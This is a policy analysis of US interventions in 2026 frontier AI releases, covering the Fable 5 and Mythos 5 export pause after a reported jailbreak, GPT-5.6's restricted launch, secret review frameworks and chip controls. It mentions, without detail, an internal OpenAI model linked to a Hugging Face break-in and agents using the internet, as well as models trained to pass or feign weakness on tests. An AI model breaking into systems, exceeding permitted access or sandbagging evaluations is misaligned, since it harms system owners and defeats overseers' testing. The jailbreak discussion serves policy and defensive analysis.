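Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these tests are right, attackers could easily get elsewhere whatever the order denied them. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the comparison.

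The officials' decision looks better given what they knew on 12 June. They could not rule out that the same trick would unlock something much worse, and anyone with an account could already use Fable 5. A pause of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend. The order is harder to defend for Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Those partners and some NSA analysts lost access for at least two weeks. Baran reports that more than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was obstructing legitimate defensive work.

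On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious use and agree release procedures with the government for future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

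### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

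OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number of partners at around 20 and says the government approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI objected to the arrangement as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users, but accepted a short delay as the most likely way to get a broad release within weeks.

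The government's testing office, then called CAISI, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes a White House official who rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

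The 13 days came at the end of a long period in which OpenAI and a few outsiders could already use GPT-5.6. The government had been previewing it for a month before the limited launch, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes the head of a software company who had been testing it "for months".

During the same weeks, OpenAI was refining and testing IM1, the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in. A review triggered by a launch would not have covered it. The executive order lets developers ask the government about models still under development, but they have little reason to do so for a model they don't intend to share.

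### What 13 and 18 days were worth

AISI found that open-weight models took four to seven months to match the best closed models at hacking. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 is about 6% to 11% of that lag, and the 18-day delay to Fable 5 is about 8% to 15%. A full 30-day review would equal 14% to 25% of it.

The effect of a delay of this size depends on how followers catch up. If they learn by collecting the new model's outputs, they have to start later and may finish up to 18 days later. If they develop the capability independently, the delay doesn't slow them and only shortens the time the public has a better American model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a week after GPT-5.6 came out, too soon to have copied much from it.

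Defenders could use the extra days only to install protection. Between May and November, maintainers of open-source software released a little over three patches a day for flaws that Anthropic had reported. At that rate they would have released about 58 in 18 days and 42 in 13 days, out of thousands still outstanding. Some of those patches may have mattered a lot, but a delay this short can't change the total much.

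Companies' changes to their safeguards are a better argument for the interventions. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests from ordinary programmers. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which suggests the improvement was real but small.

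The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a "jailbreak" (a technique for getting round safeguards) is, which could cause trouble again. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets users do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. If such a scale had existed on 12 June, Commerce might have asked for a fix instead of withdrawing the model.

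Much less is known about what changed in GPT-5.6. The Star's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making 'many changes'* (2026) reports that officials had flagged concerns and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company "made many changes through the process". He also praised the government's technical ability. Without a list of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether the review fixed a dangerous weakness or adjusted some filters. OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for ways to break the model's safeguards, so any weakness the review found would have to be one that OpenAI had missed.

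The interventions also did harm beyond the delay itself. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. A two-week delay seems unlikely to do much of either, but foreign customers saw a product disappear overnight because of a secret US government order. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. If a hospital in Lyon responds by choosing an open-weight Chinese model, which nobody can switch off, it will also be running a model with weaker safeguards.

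### The August framework and the September accord

The agencies finished designing the voluntary review by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The design was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

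Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe a leaked part of the framework that would exempt cheaper open models. The exemption spares small developers a review they might not be able to afford. It could also leave out the models that matter most if something goes wrong, since nobody can recall published weights. How serious this is depends on which models the framework exempts. It might still cover a large open-weight model, but Chinese developers have no obvious reason to volunteer for an American review.

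Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to appear weak, but this doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests classified tests with a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the review applies to them. Secrecy also favours the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted it published.

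On 29 September President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that deals more with how companies govern themselves than with individual launches. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

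The accord could cover internal deployment, which the release reviews mostly miss. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal tests might have asked why its agents were using the internet in May. It isn't yet clear whether auditors will have that access, or whether anyone will act on what they find.

### British testers and the American testing office

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving new models to AISI before release. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "because they're American companies".

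The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The White House soon reversed its position, and companies could again give Britain early access, according to a report of 11 October in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

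The security argument is weak. AISI had tested American models for years and was one of the outside bodies that confirmed how large an advance Mythos Preview was. The White House gave no public evidence of a leak in Britain, though a leak from any tester is possible. Losing AISI's early tests would also have removed a check on the American results while the American office was becoming less independent.

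*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the office's director resigned in July. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes an October plan for three senior officials at the office, by then renamed CAISSI, to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) confirmed in November that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The office still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

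Better coordination is a fair aim, since Lutnick had to check during the GPT-5.6 review that all the relevant parts of the government had tested the model. But Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices were the two that had asked OpenAI to limit it. If they also supervise the testers, they can influence the findings meant to justify their requests. Outsiders could detect this more easily if the testing office still published its research.

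### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on both the left and the right argue that the United States now in effect licenses its most capable models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases this argument on the order of events. The president promised on 2 June not to require licences, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced a model off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted a limited launch, having seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

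The White House replies that companies alone decide when to release their models. The executive order supports this, since it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. An article on the order at Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. The Constitution may be another obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting access to a model would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts rarely allow prior restraints.

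The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about what the law requires and the other about what happens to a company that refuses. The evidence favours the critics on the second question. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If the requests came before 12 June, the government turned a request into an order as soon as a company said no. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a public dispute with the government especially risky.

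The letter of 30 June states that a licence is "no longer required" to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so foreign users' access to the models had required one for 18 days. But the requirement applied to only one company, and other developers launched models in the same period without any known order.

The government has kept the power to stop a release when it chooses, and companies consult it in advance to avoid this. Calling this "licensing" still seems slightly misleading, because a normal licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The arrangement is in some ways worse for companies than a licence would be, and it is also open to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other party. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened,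 but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

The center still wants the government to be able to restrict a model, but under a temporary power granted by Congress and subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also asked for a lasting, transparent process, set out in regulation that applies equally to every leading developer.

The European Union has something closer to this. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission about any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, but the Commission can fine it or order the model off the market. China comes nearer to a true licence, because its 2023 rules on generative AI require public services that could influence opinion to undergo a security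 assessment and file with the authorities. The rules mainly cover political and other prohibited content, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. They did not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing the weights of models with strong hacking skills.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Because these controls affect training, they could in principle delay the emergence of a capability in China by much more than a few weeks.

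The effect on China's computing power looks large. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took three months on all of Colossus 2 would take about 43 months at Horinger. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

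That calculation makes Chinese developers look further behind than they are. They can combine computing power from several sites, and repeating what another developer has done usually takes less computing than doing it first. They also got Nvidia chips from smugglers and, until recently, could rent more in data centres outside China.

The rule of 19 November targets the rented chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips entirely.

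Doubling to a year would add about six months to each major release, ten times as long as Fable 5 was offline. But this is one company's expectation, reported second-hand, about a complete loss of access. A rule that requires licences may leave some access in place, and Moonshot might find other chips or train more efficiently. A delay at Moonshot also wouldn't lengthen the lag by six months if Z.ai or DeepSeek released a comparable model sooner, since attackers can use whichever open-weight model comes out first.

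Release dates so far show no slowdown. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3. All four models came out before the new rule, and a company that had already trained a model could release it on time whatever happened to its chips. The release dates of the next major versions, in 2027, will be the first useful evidence.

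The earlier controls have a longer record, but it is hard to interpret. AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking ability fell between 2025 and mid-2026, so the controls did not stop it from shrinking, though it might have shrunk faster or disappeared without them. Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips, so the controls never cut them off as completely as the text of the rules suggests. This makes the controls' record a poor guide to what a stricter version would do.

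Even effective chip controls would probably not change when a dangerous capability first appears anywhere, because American companies have usually developed such capabilities first and the controls don't limit them. The controls may even help those companies, because chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to them. The controls mainly affect how long the rest of the world has before a Chinese company publishes something similar. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls as part of the annual defence bill.
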